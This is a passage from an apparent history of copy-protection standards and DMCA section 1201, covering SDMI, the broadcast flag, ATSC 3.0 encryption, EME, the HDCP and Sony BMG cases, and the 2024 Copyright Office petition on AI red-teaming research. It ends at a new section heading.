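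### The letter and the lawsuit

The Princeton team submitted its paper to a workshop on information hiding in Pittsburgh, and the reviewers recommended it for publication. Dr Winograd of Verance urged Felten to take out the detailed measurements. On 9 April 2001 Matthew Oppenheim, an RIAA lawyer who was also secretary of the SDMI Foundation, asked the team to withdraw the paper and have the workshop's copies destroyed.

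Oppenheim argued that in the click-through agreement SDMI gave up its legal rights only over attacks made as part of the challenge. He wrote that the agreement did not cover publishing the results, which could expose the researchers to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. He sent copies of the letter to Felten's head of department, Princeton's general counsel, the workshop's programme chair and the commanding officer of the US naval laboratory where the chair worked.

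He also gave a commercial reason. The Verance watermark, one of those in the challenge, was already in use on DVD-Audio discs and in Phase I products, so publishing a weakness in it could harm a product on sale. Publication would also have shown the companies paying for the watermark, and the people buying the products, that it did not work well. Felten made a similar point when he said that people benefit from knowing the truth about what they are asked to buy.

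The workshop's programme chair withdrew the paper, and a higher committee reinstated it the next day. Rice hired outside lawyers. On 26 April Felten told the workshop that he and his co-authors would not present, because litigation was "costly, time-consuming, and uncertain" even for people with a good case. The same day, the RIAA and SDMI said they had never intended to sue.

On 6 June the team sued the RIAA, SDMI, Verance and the US Attorney General. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, represented the researchers, and USENIX, the computing association that had agreed to publish the paper, joined them as a plaintiff. They asked the court to declare that they could publish the paper and that section 1201 violated the constitutional right to free speech. The industry defendants promised not to take action over the paper, and Craver and colleagues published it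 at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2001.

Judge Garrett Brown dismissed the case on 28 November. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Final Hearing Transcript, Felten v. RIAA* (2001), he reasoned that federal courts can decide only real disputes, and that none existed because the defendants had repeatedly said they would not sue. He refused to rule on papers the team had not yet written. He therefore never decided whether publishing such research could violate section 1201.

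The two sides had drafted a settlement that cleared three named papers, but the defendants would not sign unless the researchers dropped the case. The RIAA's lawyer told the judge that nobody could give assurances about the future. The researchers chose not to appeal, citing a government statement that scientists studying access controls were not subject to the Act. Felten said in EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) that the researchers would have preferred an enforceable ruling.

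In the industry's favour, the RIAA backed down quickly and its general counsel later called the letter a mistake. But the letter had delayed the paper by about four months, even though the researchers had two universities behind them and nobody had tested its legal argument. Other researchers were also cautious. Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, stated in a declaration listed in EFF's *Felten, et al., v. RIAA, et al* that he had found severe flaws in HDCP, the cable encryption. He would not publish the details because he sometimes travelled to the United States and feared arrest or a lawsuit. Formal exemptions for security researchers came later.

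### Why SDMI failed

SDMI met in Amsterdam in mid-May 2001 and announced that it had "no consensus" on any combination of the Phase II technologies. Its spokesman told TWICE, an electronics trade publication, that a decision needed something "pretty close to unanimity". Members agreed to meet again in September, but SDMI was inactive from then on. Chiariglione had already left for another job. An antitrust filing that April, which the Department of Justice published in June, removed 27 members from SDMI's membership list and added nine.

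Chiariglione blames the technology, because SDMI could not find a watermark that expert listeners could not hear. This was a real obstacle, and the Princeton results made it worse. But studios kept selling DVDs after hackers broke CSS in 1999, and labels could likewise have adopted an imperfect watermark, as they did in Phase I.

Salon's account puts more weight on the members' conflicting interests. Companies that profited from MP3 players or from their own DRM systems had little reason to compromise, and the near-unanimity rule let a small group of them block a decision. The rule also prevented either the labels or the device makers from imposing terms on the other members, but it did not protect consumers, who had no representative.

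MP3 was probably the main reason SDMI failed. Napster, a service that let users copy songs from one another's computers, and its successors spread while SDMI was still holding meetings, and according to Salon, tens of millions of people downloaded such programs. Even if SDMI had found a perfect watermark and adopted it unanimously, customers could still have bought ordinary MP3 players and filled them from their own CDs. Agreement in 1999 might have put more protected players in the shops, but Sony's experience suggests that they would have sold poorly. Sony built an SDMI player that Chiariglione calls a "technology jewel", but found that people wouldn't buy a device without plenty of music to play on it.

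### The labels give up DRM on downloads

Without a common standard, the labels sold downloads through competing DRM systems. In 2002, songs from pressplay, a service the labels ran, didn't work with the software for its rival MusicNet. Neither service's downloads played on a Rio or an iPod. Apple opened its iTunes Music Store in 2003 with its own DRM system. A customer could move a purchased song to any iPod in the household, but moving it between computers was harder.

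*Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (Zhang 2014) describes how the major labels gave up DRM on downloads. In April 2007 EMI became the first to drop it from its whole catalogue. Barney Wragg, then EMI's head of digital operations, told Zhang that DRM made music cumbersome to use and had never stopped flagrant piracy. He said the other labels stopped inviting him to industry meetings. The head of Warner Music had publicly defended DRM, but that autumn Warner, Universal and Sony released part of their catalogues without it on Amazon's new music store. By April 2009 they had agreed to do the same on iTunes, which had more than 80 per cent of online music sales.

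Customers could now play purchased songs on any device and keep them if a store closed. This change came from the labels' commercial decisions, not from a court or a standards body. Uploading a song for strangers to copy was still illegal under copyright law.

Because the labels dropped DRM at different times, Zhang could estimate the effect on sales. The study covers 5,864 albums by 634 artists on the four major labels, with monthly US sales figures from Nielsen SoundScan. Zhang compared the change in EMI's digital sales after April 2007 with the change in the other labels' digital sales over the same period, through April 2009. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes influences common to all the labels, such as the general growth of downloading. Zhang also adjusted for fixed differences between albums and for each album's sales in physical shops.

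Dropping DRM raised EMI's digital sales by about 10 per cent. The gain was about 30 per cent for albums that had sold fewer than 25,000 copies in their first three years, and Zhang found no statistically significant effect on bestsellers. This is probably because people discovered obscure music when friends could share it. Less popular albums that EMI's artists had made for other labels also sold better, although those albums had not changed.

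Only EMI switched early, and it chose when, so something else about the label might explain part of the gain. Zhang found no upward trend in EMI's relative sales before the switch, and considers the comparison between EMI's own popular and obscure albums more reliable than the overall figure. The partial release on Amazon makes the comparison less clear from autumn 2007, but EMI's sales had already jumped by then.

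The finding on bestsellers is also much less certain than the one on obscure albums. For albums that had sold over a million copies, the estimate is consistent with anything from a fall in sales of about a third to a rise of about a quarter. Those albums made up less than a tenth of the sample but more than two-thirds of its sales, so it is unclear whether dropping DRM helped or hurt the music that earned the labels most of their money.

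## 2002 to 2026: broadcast television and the attempt to give a private specification legal force

The record labels could not control MP3 players because manufacturers did not need a licence to build them. The film studios had the same problem with free television. American stations broadcast their programmes unscrambled, so the studios had no key to withhold from a company that built an unrestricted receiver. As stations moved to digital broadcasting, the studios asked the government to make every manufacturer follow an industry specification.

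### A marker in the signal

The specification described a broadcast flag, a few bits of data in a digital television signal that mark a programme as not to be redistributed freely over the internet. The flag does not scramble the programme, so a receiver that ignores it can still show, copy and forward the programme. The flag was part of a public standard from the Advanced Television Systems Committee (ATSC), which writes American broadcast standards. The dispute was over whether manufacturers had to make receivers that complied with the flag, and how those receivers could record a programme or pass it to another device.

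The Broadcast Protection Discussion Subgroup (BPDG) worked on these questions from November 2001 to June 2002. It was part of the CPTWG, the forum that had helped to negotiate DVD encryption. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, later counted more than 80 participants from the electronics, computer, film, cable and broadcast industries. Next TV's *Raising the flag on copy protection* put the group at about 230 executives. The studios' trade association, the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), told the Senate that the subgroup had grown out of the MPAA's long negotiations with the "5C" companies, five device makers including Sony, Intel and Toshiba. These companies had their own system, DTCP, for encrypting video sent between home devices, and stood to gain if the rules approved it.

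Critics could attend the discussion group's meetings, and EFF, a digital-rights organization, took part in every one, according to its *FNPRM Comments*. The Free Software Foundation joined when it became clear that the rules would cover some free software. Kuhn, writing for the foundation in *"Broadcast Protection" discussion group flustered by public outcry*, said the rules would effectively forbid such programs from decoding high-definition television.

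The co-chairs, one each from the content, electronics and computer industries, issued their final report on 3 June 2002. Participants had agreed on how to signal protection but not on who would approve protection technologies or which devices in a home could share a programme. Philips, Thomson and Zenith (2002), three television makers, complained that the draft "systematically overstates the extent of agreement" and that it attributed objections to "a few companies". EFF's *Comments on the Final Report of the Broadcast Protection Discussion Group* (2002) was a joint dissent with the publisher of Linux Journal, the Free Software Foundation and others. In Next TV's *Copy-protection report issued*, a spokesman for the chairman of the House committee responsible for broadcasting said that a supposed consensus document contained "an awful lot of dissenting opinions".

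Open meetings therefore gave the critics a public record of their objections but little influence over what came next. The MPAA and the 5C companies revised their own joint proposal and sent it to the FCC.

### The rule of November 2003

The FCC asked for comments in August 2002 and received thousands. Its order, *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003), required all devices with digital television tuners, including computers, to obey the broadcast flag if they were built on or after 1 July 2005. The order's compliance and robustness rules started from the studios' joint proposal but left out parts the FCC thought unnecessary.

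Viewers could still copy programmes for themselves, because the FCC aimed only to stop mass distribution over the internet. But a disc recorded on a new, compliant machine would not play on an existing DVD player. Broadcasters could also flag anything they liked, and two of the five commissioners dissented in part because this included works already in the public domain. One of them, Michael Copps, also objected to flags on news.

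A receiver could send a flagged programme in digital form only to outputs and recorders that used an approved protection technology. The BPDG had called the list of these technologies Table A. The studios and the 5C companies proposed criteria for the list, but the FCC postponed a permanent procedure and would make the interim decisions itself. A company would certify that its technology was suitable, the FCC would publish the application, and anyone could object. In a press release, the FCC (2003) promised "objective criteria aimed at promoting innovation".

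In August 2004 the FCC approved 13 technologies, including DTCP. It also approved a system from TiVo, a maker of video recorders, that let customers send recordings to their own devices over the internet, although the studios and the National Football League (NFL) had opposed it. A small company with a new kind of recorder would still have needed either a licence for an approved technology or FCC approval for its own, but the companies behind the first draft had no veto.

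### Would good programmes leave free television?

Studios, networks and sports leagues told the FCC that without protection they would move their most valuable programmes to pay television, which was already encrypted. A programme that anyone could download would also be worth less in repeats and to foreign broadcasters. The MPAA predicted that downloading a high-definition film would soon take less time than watching it.

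Opponents thought the danger was remote. By one estimate, uploading an hour of high-definition television could take up to four days on an ordinary home connection. EFF pointed out that the television programmes already circulating online came from analogue broadcasts or cable. But some civil-liberties advocates took the long-term risk seriously. The Center for Democracy and Technology told the FCC that the industry's concerns "have merit" and that it was reasonable to seek a solution early.

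The FCC conceded that the threat was "not imminent" but wanted to act before people bought millions of receivers that ignored the flag. It cited DVDs as evidence that an imperfect "speed bump" could be enough, since the studios earned a record $11.6 billion from them in 2002 even though hackers had broken CSS. But those sales also make the studios' threat to abandon free television less credible.

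The FCC also considered having stations encrypt their signals. It decided against it because encryption would make existing sets obsolete, and because it had no evidence that the extra security was worth the cost to viewers. Stations later began encrypting programmes anyway.

### American Library Association v. FCC

Nine library and consumer groups challenged the rule, including EFF and the advocacy group Public Knowledge. They first had to show that the rule would injure someone they represented. The federal appeals court in Washington asked for more evidence of this in March 2005, and the groups filed 13 sworn statements.

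To challenge the broadcast flag rule, the libraries had to show that it would probably harm at least one of their members. Peggy Hoon, a librarian at North Carolina State University, described how the libraries there helped a professor put short clips from Univision, a Spanish-language network, on a password-protected site for a distance-learning course. Nobody disputed that this was lawful, but the rule was likely to make it impossible. The MPAA replied that the fault would lie with manufacturers who failed to get a suitable device approved. The D.C. Circuit called that argument "specious" in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2005).

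The court then turned to the FCC's authority. No statute mentioned the flag, so the FCC relied on its "ancillary" jurisdiction, a power to act where Congress has given no specific instruction. The FCC can use this power only if the subject falls within the general law on communication by wire or radio and the rule reasonably helps the FCC carry out a duty Congress has assigned to it.

The FCC argued that a television set met the first condition because the Communications Act covers "apparatus" that is "incidental to" a transmission. Judge Harry Edwards answered that the Act covers a set only while it is receiving a broadcast. The flag has no effect until the broadcast is over, when the viewer tries to send the programme somewhere else. The rule therefore failed the first condition, and the court did not need to consider the second.

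Earlier laws supported this reading. Congress authorised the FCC in 1962 to require that television sets receive every channel, and in 1982 to set standards for protecting home electronics from radio interference. Neither law would have been necessary if the FCC already had general power over receivers.

The court struck down the requirement on 6 May 2005, eight weeks before it was due to take effect. It did not decide whether the flag conflicted with copyright law or whether the FCC had judged the threat to programming correctly. Congress could still have authorised the same rule. In 2006 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a telecommunications bill that would have done so. Its chairman, Ted Stevens, sponsored the bill, but the full Senate never voted on it. The FCC deleted the unused rule in 2011.

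### What happened to the programmes

Programming did not leave broadcast television as predicted. Full-power stations ended analogue broadcasting in June 2009 without a broadcast flag rule, and the main networks kept showing popular drama and live sport free in high definition. The NFL's agreements with CBS, Fox and NBC run through 2033, according to Lon.TV's *ATSC 3.0 Update* (2026).

Some programmes did leave free television. In March 2026 Gray, a large owner of television stations, complained to the FCC about how much sport had moved to streaming services and "behind paywalls". This does not clearly confirm the studios' warning, because streaming services also pay for sport out of subscriptions, which free stations do not have. Nobody can say how many of those games a flag would have kept on free television. The evidence against the FCC's claim that free television would deteriorate without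 the rule is much stronger.

### Encryption returns with ATSC 3.0

In 2017 the FCC allowed stations to adopt ATSC 3.0, a newer broadcast standard that supports sharper pictures and internet features. Most existing sets cannot receive it, so a full-power station that adopts it must also keep its main channel on the older standard, ATSC 1.0, usually by sharing a transmitter with another local station. By October 2025 stations had launched ATSC 3.0 in more than 90 markets, which together contain over 70 per cent of the population, according to the FCC's *Authorizing Permissive Use of the "Next Generation" Broadcast Television Standard* (2025).

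The new standard, ATSC 3.0, lets a station encrypt its programmes. The FCC does not require encryption, and in 2017 it said only that viewers must not need special equipment supplied and programmed by the broadcaster. The ATSC 3.0 Security Authority (A3SA) runs the encryption system. Its founders are ABC, CBS, Fox, NBCUniversal, Univision and Pearl TV, a group of large station owners. The FCC observed that A3SA appears to have no formal relationship with ATSC and does not seem to be a standards body.

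A3SA runs two programmes. The first encrypts broadcasts with Widevine, Google's DRM system. Stations pay A3SA between $1,000 and $2,000 a year for content protection, depending on market size. Manufacturers need A3SA's approval before their devices can decrypt the signal. ATSC's *Digital Rights Management (DRM)* (2026) advises manufacturers on how to implement this, partly through Encrypted Media Extensions, the interface that web browsers use for protected video.

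The second programme is signal signing, in which a station attaches a digital certificate to show that the signal is genuine and unaltered. ATSC's standard requires even stations that do not encrypt to sign their signals. A signal certificate costs $998 a year. From a date A3SA calls "high noon", approved receivers will either block unsigned signals or display an error message. Weigel Broadcasting, a station owner, told the FCC that websites can buy certificates from more than 100 suppliers, while television stations have only one practical source. Weigel fears that A3SA could take a licensed station off most screens by revoking its certificate. The association of low-power stations warned that the fees could put small broadcasters out of business.

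### Recorders and independent device makers

SiliconDust, a small American company, sold the first ATSC 3.0 receiver box in October 2020. Its HDHomeRun takes the signal from an aerial and sends it over a home network to televisions, phones and computers. It became the best-selling ATSC 3.0 box on Amazon, but it has not obtained approval to work with encrypted channels. When stations began to encrypt, many owners lost channels they had bought the box to watch.

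Pearl TV and SiliconDust blame each other. Pearl TV says the box lacks a necessary Widevine licence and contains a chip from a subsidiary of Huawei, which the US government treats as a security threat. SiliconDust replies that it does not need the licence and that A3SA's backers invented these requirements seven months after its player devices had passed certification. According to *Encryption* (2026), a discussion on SiliconDust's forum, the box also has to leave the programme encrypted as it crosses the home network, so each phone or television must decrypt it, and A3SA has no way to do this on some devices that can already play Netflix.

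The chip might justify refusing this box, but it does not explain why other devices are excluded. Commenters told the FCC that reliance on Widevine excludes Apple and Microsoft devices that use other DRM systems. Some sets with the official NEXTGEN TV logo cannot show encrypted channels, because the logo and A3SA's approval are separate programmes. Public Knowledge (2025) and other consumer groups argued that certification suppresses competition. They said that start-ups, open-source projects and academic developers could not afford it, and that a device might stop working when its licence expired after 10 or 30 years. A3SA says it applies its policies equally to all manufacturers of a given type of device. Outsiders have trouble checking this because the licence terms are confidential. Weigel says A3SA would not discuss a licence with a broadcaster that had not signed a non-disclosure agreement.

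A3SA's recording terms are more generous than those of the DVD licence. Viewers may make unlimited copies, keep them indefinitely and skip the advertisements. But A3SA guarantees this only for programmes that a station also broadcasts in ATSC 1.0. If the station drops the older signal, viewers lose both the guarantee and the unencrypted alternative.

### The viewers' campaign

Lon Seidman and Tyler Kleinle, who run YouTube channels about television technology, led a campaign against the encryption. They told the FCC in August 2025 that well over half the smart televisions and streaming boxes in use did not comply with A3SA's rules. Thousands of viewers also wrote to oppose DRM on free television.

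Broadcasters make much the same case as in 2003. In TV Tech's *Gray Stresses Importance of DRM for NextGen TV in FCC Sports Probe*, Gray says that professional leagues demand DRM wherever it is technically feasible. Broadcasters have also cited a US government report on piracy, but Seidman replies on his site, Lon.TV, that nothing in the report indicates theft of broadcast signals. Encryption can do little against piracy at present, because the rules require stations to broadcast essentially the same main programmes unencrypted in ATSC 1.0. It would matter much more once that signal ended, and A3SA also values it for "future monetization opportunities".

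In 2026 the argument moved to emergency alerts, which Weigel said ATSC 3.0 threatened. A3SA blamed the way two devices had implemented DRM (Winslow, *A3SA Disputes Weigel Assertions that NextGen TV Threatens EAS*, 2026). SiliconDust then asked stations to drop encryption for a national alert test on 17 November, arguing in a letter to the FCC that they had the time and ability to do so (Kurz, *SiliconDust Continues Push for Dropping 3.0 Encryption During Nationwide EAS Test*, 2026). The AWARN Alliance, which promotes emergency alerts on the new standard, called the request "inappropriate" (Kurz, *AWARN*, 2026). SiliconDust said that three services removed encryption for the test and most did not (Radio & Television Business Report, *Silicondust*, 2026).

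### A public rule and a private licence

The broadcast flag needed a government order because manufacturers could easily ignore it, but encryption does not, because A3SA controls the keys and section 1201 deters anyone from selling a device that bypasses the encryption. Broadcasters have therefore gained more control over receivers through a private licence than they sought through the FCC in 2003, under a proposal that would have let existing sets keep working.

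The public route also gave opponents more chances to object. The FCC published its reasons, took objections to each protection technology and approved TiVo's system against the studios' wishes. A librarian's account of one Spanish course was then enough to get a court to review the whole rule. A3SA has no comparable procedure for its decisions, and a library that objected to one would have no agency order to challenge.

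An AI safety standard would be in the same position as the broadcast flag, because there is no decryption key to withhold from developers who don't follow it. Without a law, compliance would depend on some other pressure, such as customers refusing to buy from those developers.

### The FCC's undecided proceeding

In February 2025 the National Association of Broadcasters asked the FCC to end ATSC 1.0 broadcasts by full-power stations, in February 2028 in the 55 largest markets and two years later elsewhere. It also asked for a rule requiring every new television to include an ATSC 3.0 tuner. In October 2025 the FCC proposed letting stations stop broadcasting in ATSC 1.0 when they chose. It made no definite proposal on encryption or the tuner requirement and asked for comments on both.

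A tuner rule would combine the two approaches by requiring manufacturers to include the tuner while leaving them dependent on a private body for permission to show encrypted programmes. The consumer groups said this would "outsource the operability of broadcast reception to a private entity". They also argued that the 2005 ruling leaves the FCC without authority to grant the broadcasters' petition. The broadcasters rely on the 1962 law, which lets the FCC require sets to receive every channel adequately. The FCC asked whether a set adequately receives a channel it cannot decrypt, and whether encrypted television still counts as "broadcasting" under the Communications Act.

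The limits on the FCC's authority that freed receivers from the broadcast flag may also make it harder for the agency to protect home recording from private restrictions. The FCC asked whether it could make A3SA's recording promises binding on all ATSC 3.0 broadcasts, but noted that the same appeals court had struck down similar rules for satellite television in 2013.

By early December 2026 the FCC had adopted no final rules and set no date for ending ATSC 1.0. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said at a conference on 2 December that the agency was not "all in" on ATSC 3.0 and was also considering a different broadcast technology, an auction of the stations' frequencies, and no action at all (Tayloe and Daneman 2026, *Carr*). He expected the FCC to take up broadcasters' spectrum in 2027. At the same conference a Gray executive said that manufacturers would be reluctant to commit to ATSC 3.0 equipment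 without a firm end date for ATSC 1.0.

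## 2012 to 2023: Encrypted Media Extensions at the World Wide Web Consortium

ATSC 3.0 incorporates Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), an interface that employees of Google, Microsoft and Netflix drafted for web browsers. In February 2012 these companies proposed it to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the open consortium that develops specifications for web pages.

Unlike the bodies that license DVD and ATSC 3.0 encryption, the W3C gave the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) the same single vote as Google and let the public read and comment on the drafts. Critics of DRM used this access to improve the specification, but they could not get the companies to promise legal protection for people who study the software behind it.

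### One playback, step by step

Browsers once needed a plug-in, an extra program such as Adobe Flash or Microsoft Silverlight, to play protected films. EME replaces the plug-in with a set of commands that let a web page deal with DRM software in the browser or the operating system. The standard calls this software a content decryption module. Each module works with one or more "key systems", such as Google's Widevine or Microsoft's PlayReady. Under the current draft of the second version, W3C's *Encrypted Media Extensions* (2026), a typical playback works like this:

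1. The page asks the browser whether it supports a particular key system and the video formats the page needs. If it does, the page connects the key system to its video player.
2. The browser starts to read the film. The pictures and sound are unreadable without a key, but the file's outer wrapper is not, so the browser can find a block of data that identifies the necessary keys. It gives this block to the page.
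3. The page opens a session and passes the block to the decryption module, which produces a licence request.
4. The page sends the request to a licence server. If the customer is entitled to watch, the server returns a licence that contains the key and any conditions on its use.
5. The page gives the licence to the module. If the module can meet the conditions, such as an approved connection to the screen, it unscrambles the film and the video plays.

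The standard covers the exchanges between the page and the browser. It does not specify how a module works internally, what conditions a film company may set or who may obtain a module. The only key system that every browser with EME must support is Clear Key, in which the page supplies the key. Studios have little use for Clear Key because a customer can find the key and copy the film.

### An open interface to a closed module

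EME met the W3C's usual conditions for an open standard. Anyone can read it and build a browser that follows it, and participating members license their patents on it without charge. W3C staff could therefore insist in 2016 that "EME is not a DRM standard".

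## Who may study a protected system, 1998 to 2026

The W3C's members never agreed to a covenant protecting security researchers, so anyone who studied the DRM software used by a web browser still had to rely on the exceptions and exemptions to section 1201. Researchers had already seen that publishing their findings could put them at legal risk, first with the encryption on television cables and then with the DRM on a batch of music CDs.

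### HDCP and a paper its author withheld

Intel developed HDCP, which encrypts the signal on the cable between player and screen. HDCP also has to let each device verify that the other has a licence, according to *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

In the original version, the licensing body kept a secret 40-by-40 table of numbers, S. The table was symmetric, so the number in row 3, column 7 equaled the number in row 7, column 3. Each device had a public identifier, a column of 40 ones and zeros, and a set of 40 secret keys, which the licensing body calculated by multiplying S by the identifier.

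A player with identifier *a* and a screen with identifier *b* exchange identifiers. The player adds up its own secret keys at the positions where *b* has a one, which gives *b*ᵀS*a*. The screen does the same with *a* and gets *a*ᵀS*b*. Because S is symmetric, the two totals are equal, and the devices share a key that never travelled along the cable.

The weakness is that a device's secret keys are computed from its identifier and the system's master key, S, by simple multiplication and addition. Someone who extracts the keys from about forty devices with suitably different identifiers can solve the equations for S and then create valid keys for any number of new devices. The licensing body could blacklist a stolen identifier, but it could not blacklist every identifier.

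The Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson did not publish his HDCP findings for fear of American law, though he said in *Censorship in action* (August 2001) that he had already written the paper. He told IT World Canada (2001) that an experienced person could recover the HDCP master key in about two weeks. In July 2001, the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer visiting the United States, over a program his employer sold for unlocking Adobe's electronic books. A jury later acquitted the employer.

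Ferguson stayed silent, but the weakness became public later in 2001, when Scott Crosby, Ian Goldberg and three colleagues published an attack on HDCP that used the same kind of algebra. Nobody sued them. The law deterred one expert but not others, so its effect is hard to predict from its text alone.

In September 2010 somebody posted the HDCP master key online, and Intel confirmed within days that it worked. Princeton CITP's post *HDCP* had predicted that the system would fail "catastrophically" in this way. It argued that standard cryptography would have avoided the problem and, without definite proof, that the designers had probably chosen the weaker scheme deliberately.

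The leak of the HDCP master key did less damage than the break of DVD encryption. Schneier (2010) relayed one explanation in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, that HDCP needs special hardware, so nobody could simply post a program like DeCSS. A reader replied that a film needs copying only once before it can spread across the internet. Manufacturers kept taking licences because section 1201 and the licence terms still applied after the leak.

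### The Sony BMG discs

In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold CDs that installed copy-protection software on customers' Windows computers. One of the company's two systems, XCP, used a rootkit, software that alters an operating system to hide things from the computer's owner. XCP hid every file whose name began with a certain five characters, so a virus writer could hide a virus on any computer running XCP by starting its file name with those characters.

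Mark Russinovich, a Windows specialist, found the rootkit on his own computer and published his analysis on 31 October 2005. Alex Halderman, a graduate student who worked with Felten at Princeton, had already found security problems in Sony BMG's software but had delayed publishing them for several weeks while he took legal advice about section 1201. Felten had received the record industry's letter about his own paper four years earlier.

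Malicious programs that used XCP to hide appeared within two weeks of Russinovich's article. Sony BMG then offered an uninstaller, but Felten and Halderman found that it created a worse security hole, which let any web page run a program on the customer's computer. In November the company recalled the XCP discs. It had shipped about 4.7 million, and customers had bought about 2.1 million.

Nobody knows how many infections an earlier warning would have prevented. Publication also had a downside, since the malicious programs came after it. But Sony BMG withdrew the discs only after the public learned of the problem, and while Halderman consulted lawyers, people went on buying CDs whose copy protection made their computers less secure when they played them.

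### Exemptions for security research

The Librarian of Congress responded in November 2006 with an exemption for testing CDs whose copy protection created security flaws. By then Sony BMG had withdrawn the discs. A similar exemption for video games on personal computers followed in 2010. Each exemption covered one kind of product, so a researcher who suspected a problem in a car or an insulin pump had to wait up to three years for the next rulemaking and then persuade the Copyright Office that the problem was worth studying.

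In 2015, after a group of academics asked for a broader exemption, the Librarian of Congress allowed good-faith security research on consumer devices, voting machines, motor vehicles and implanted medical devices that no patient would use. Researchers had to work on a lawfully acquired device in a controlled environment and break no other law. They had to wait a year before starting on anything except voting machines, a delay that gave other federal agencies time to react.

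Later rounds removed some of these limits. In 2018 the Librarian dropped the list of devices and extended the exemption to computer systems and networks whose owner or operator had given permission. In 2021 the Librarian ended the rule that researchers lost the exemption if they broke any other law, even one unrelated to copyright. They can still be liable under that other law.

Two of the 2015 proponents, Matt Blaze of Georgetown University and Steven Bellovin of Columbia, applied for renewal again in August 2026. In *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, Blaze and Bellovin (2026) state under penalty of perjury that copyright holders had threatened to sue one of them in the previous three years over his research on voting software. They also know of software makers who have threatened journalists for reporting on security research. They cite the Voting Village, an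 annual event at the DEF CON hacking conference where participants look for flaws in voting machines, as work that depends on the exemption. After a decade in force, the exemption has evidently not stopped companies from threatening to sue.

### Green v. Department of Justice

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Huang, an engineer, asked a federal court in July 2016 to strike down section 1201 on free-speech grounds. Green wanted to publish a book on the security of protected devices. Huang wanted to sell a device that would let people add captions or commentary to HDCP-protected video. EFF represented them, as it had represented Felten.

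The trial judge dismissed Green and Huang's broadest claims in 2019 and refused in 2021 to block enforcement while the rest of the case continued. In December 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. The government had conceded that Green's book would not violate the ban, so the court saw no real threat to him. It held that Huang was unlikely to win because the law targets what his code does, whatever ideas the code might express.

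The same court rejected the broad claims in August 2024. Green and Huang had argued that the rulemaking held every three years amounts to censorship, since people must ask an official's permission before they can speak. The judges answered that the law regulates circumvention, most of which is not speech.

Green obtained a useful concession, much as Felten had in 2001. But researchers still have no ruling that would protect the next paper if a company objected to it. They depend on the goodwill of whoever could sue them and on an exemption that expires every three years.

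### Counting research that never happened

Nobody has a reliable count of the research that section 1201 prevented. In a survey of more than 400 security researchers, published in 2016 by a working group that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) convened, 60 per cent cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. The respondents were volunteers, and the question covered legal threats in general, including those under hacking law. Because it asked about disclosure, the survey might have missed researchers who avoided risky subjects altogether.

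Individual accounts are more specific but come from people with a stake in the outcome. EFF, campaigning for the W3C covenant, noted that prominent researchers had told the Copyright Office that the law kept them from reporting flaws. The artist Tim Boucher, writing to the Office about AI, described a "real chilling effect" on independent testers like himself. The cases of Ferguson and Halderman are stronger evidence, because each had found a specific flaw and held back. These cases establish that the law sometimes delays or suppresses findings, but not how often.

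### The petition for AI research

The rulemaking that ended in 2024 was the clearest test of how far this body of law applies to AI. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to circumvent access controls on generative AI models in order to study their biases. Two policy groups, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy, and HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security testers, asked for a wider exemption that would also cover research into other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery or material that infringes copyright.

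Proponents of a new exemption argued that it was needed because the existing one covers security. A tester who gets a model to discriminate by race has found a serious fault, but perhaps not a security flaw. A group of academics including Kevin Klyman supported the proponents and suggested replacing "alignment" in the draft with "trustworthiness", which they considered a broader and better-known term.

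The petition had support inside government. The Justice Department's computer-crime section wrote to stress the value of such research, and NTIA, which the Copyright Office must consult, favoured enabling it. In *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner’s Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming*, Cohen quotes Senator Mark Warner calling the research "essential to ensuring public safety and equity". Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults.

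DVD CCA and AACS LA, the licensing bodies for DVD and Blu-ray encryption, were among the opponents. Manufacturers had begun putting AI into televisions and disc players, and the licensing bodies feared that a right to probe any AI system would become a right to probe their own products. At the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), held on 17 April, AACS LA raised the case of a Blu-ray player with AI inside. A trade association for app developers and a coalition of copyright owners also opposed the proposal as too broad and too early, and the coalition called it a "back-door mechanism to create new law".

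The opponents' most effective argument was that the researchers had not identified any access control they needed to bypass. Passwords control access to AI services, but nobody proposed to bypass them. The researchers' actual obstacle was the companies' terms of use, which the Copyright Office cannot change.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) accepts that the research is socially important but finds that the conduct described does not appear to implicate section 1201. AI companies run their models on their own platforms and decide who may use them, so they could still shut a researcher out even if the law allowed circumvention. The Register of Copyrights suggested that Congress might want to act and invited researchers to return with evidence that section 1201 itself was hindering their work. The Librarian of Congress adopted all of the Register's recommendations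 in October 2024, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

Supporters of the petition found some comfort in this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* interprets the decision as placing common AI testing techniques outside section 1201. It also warns that the ban probably still applies to testers who have to break encryption for a purpose other than security, and that good-faith AI research has no clear safe harbour, meaning a rule or promise that protects researchers from lawsuits or account bans. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* attributes the refusal partly to insufficient evidence that section 1201 deterred testing. That understates the Register's reasoning, because better evidence that testers were deterred would not have helped if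 a contract was what deterred them.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will get a full review because its renewal was opposed. The security research exemption should therefore continue from October 2027 to October 2030. The Office has sorted requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies a month later.

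### What restricts AI testers

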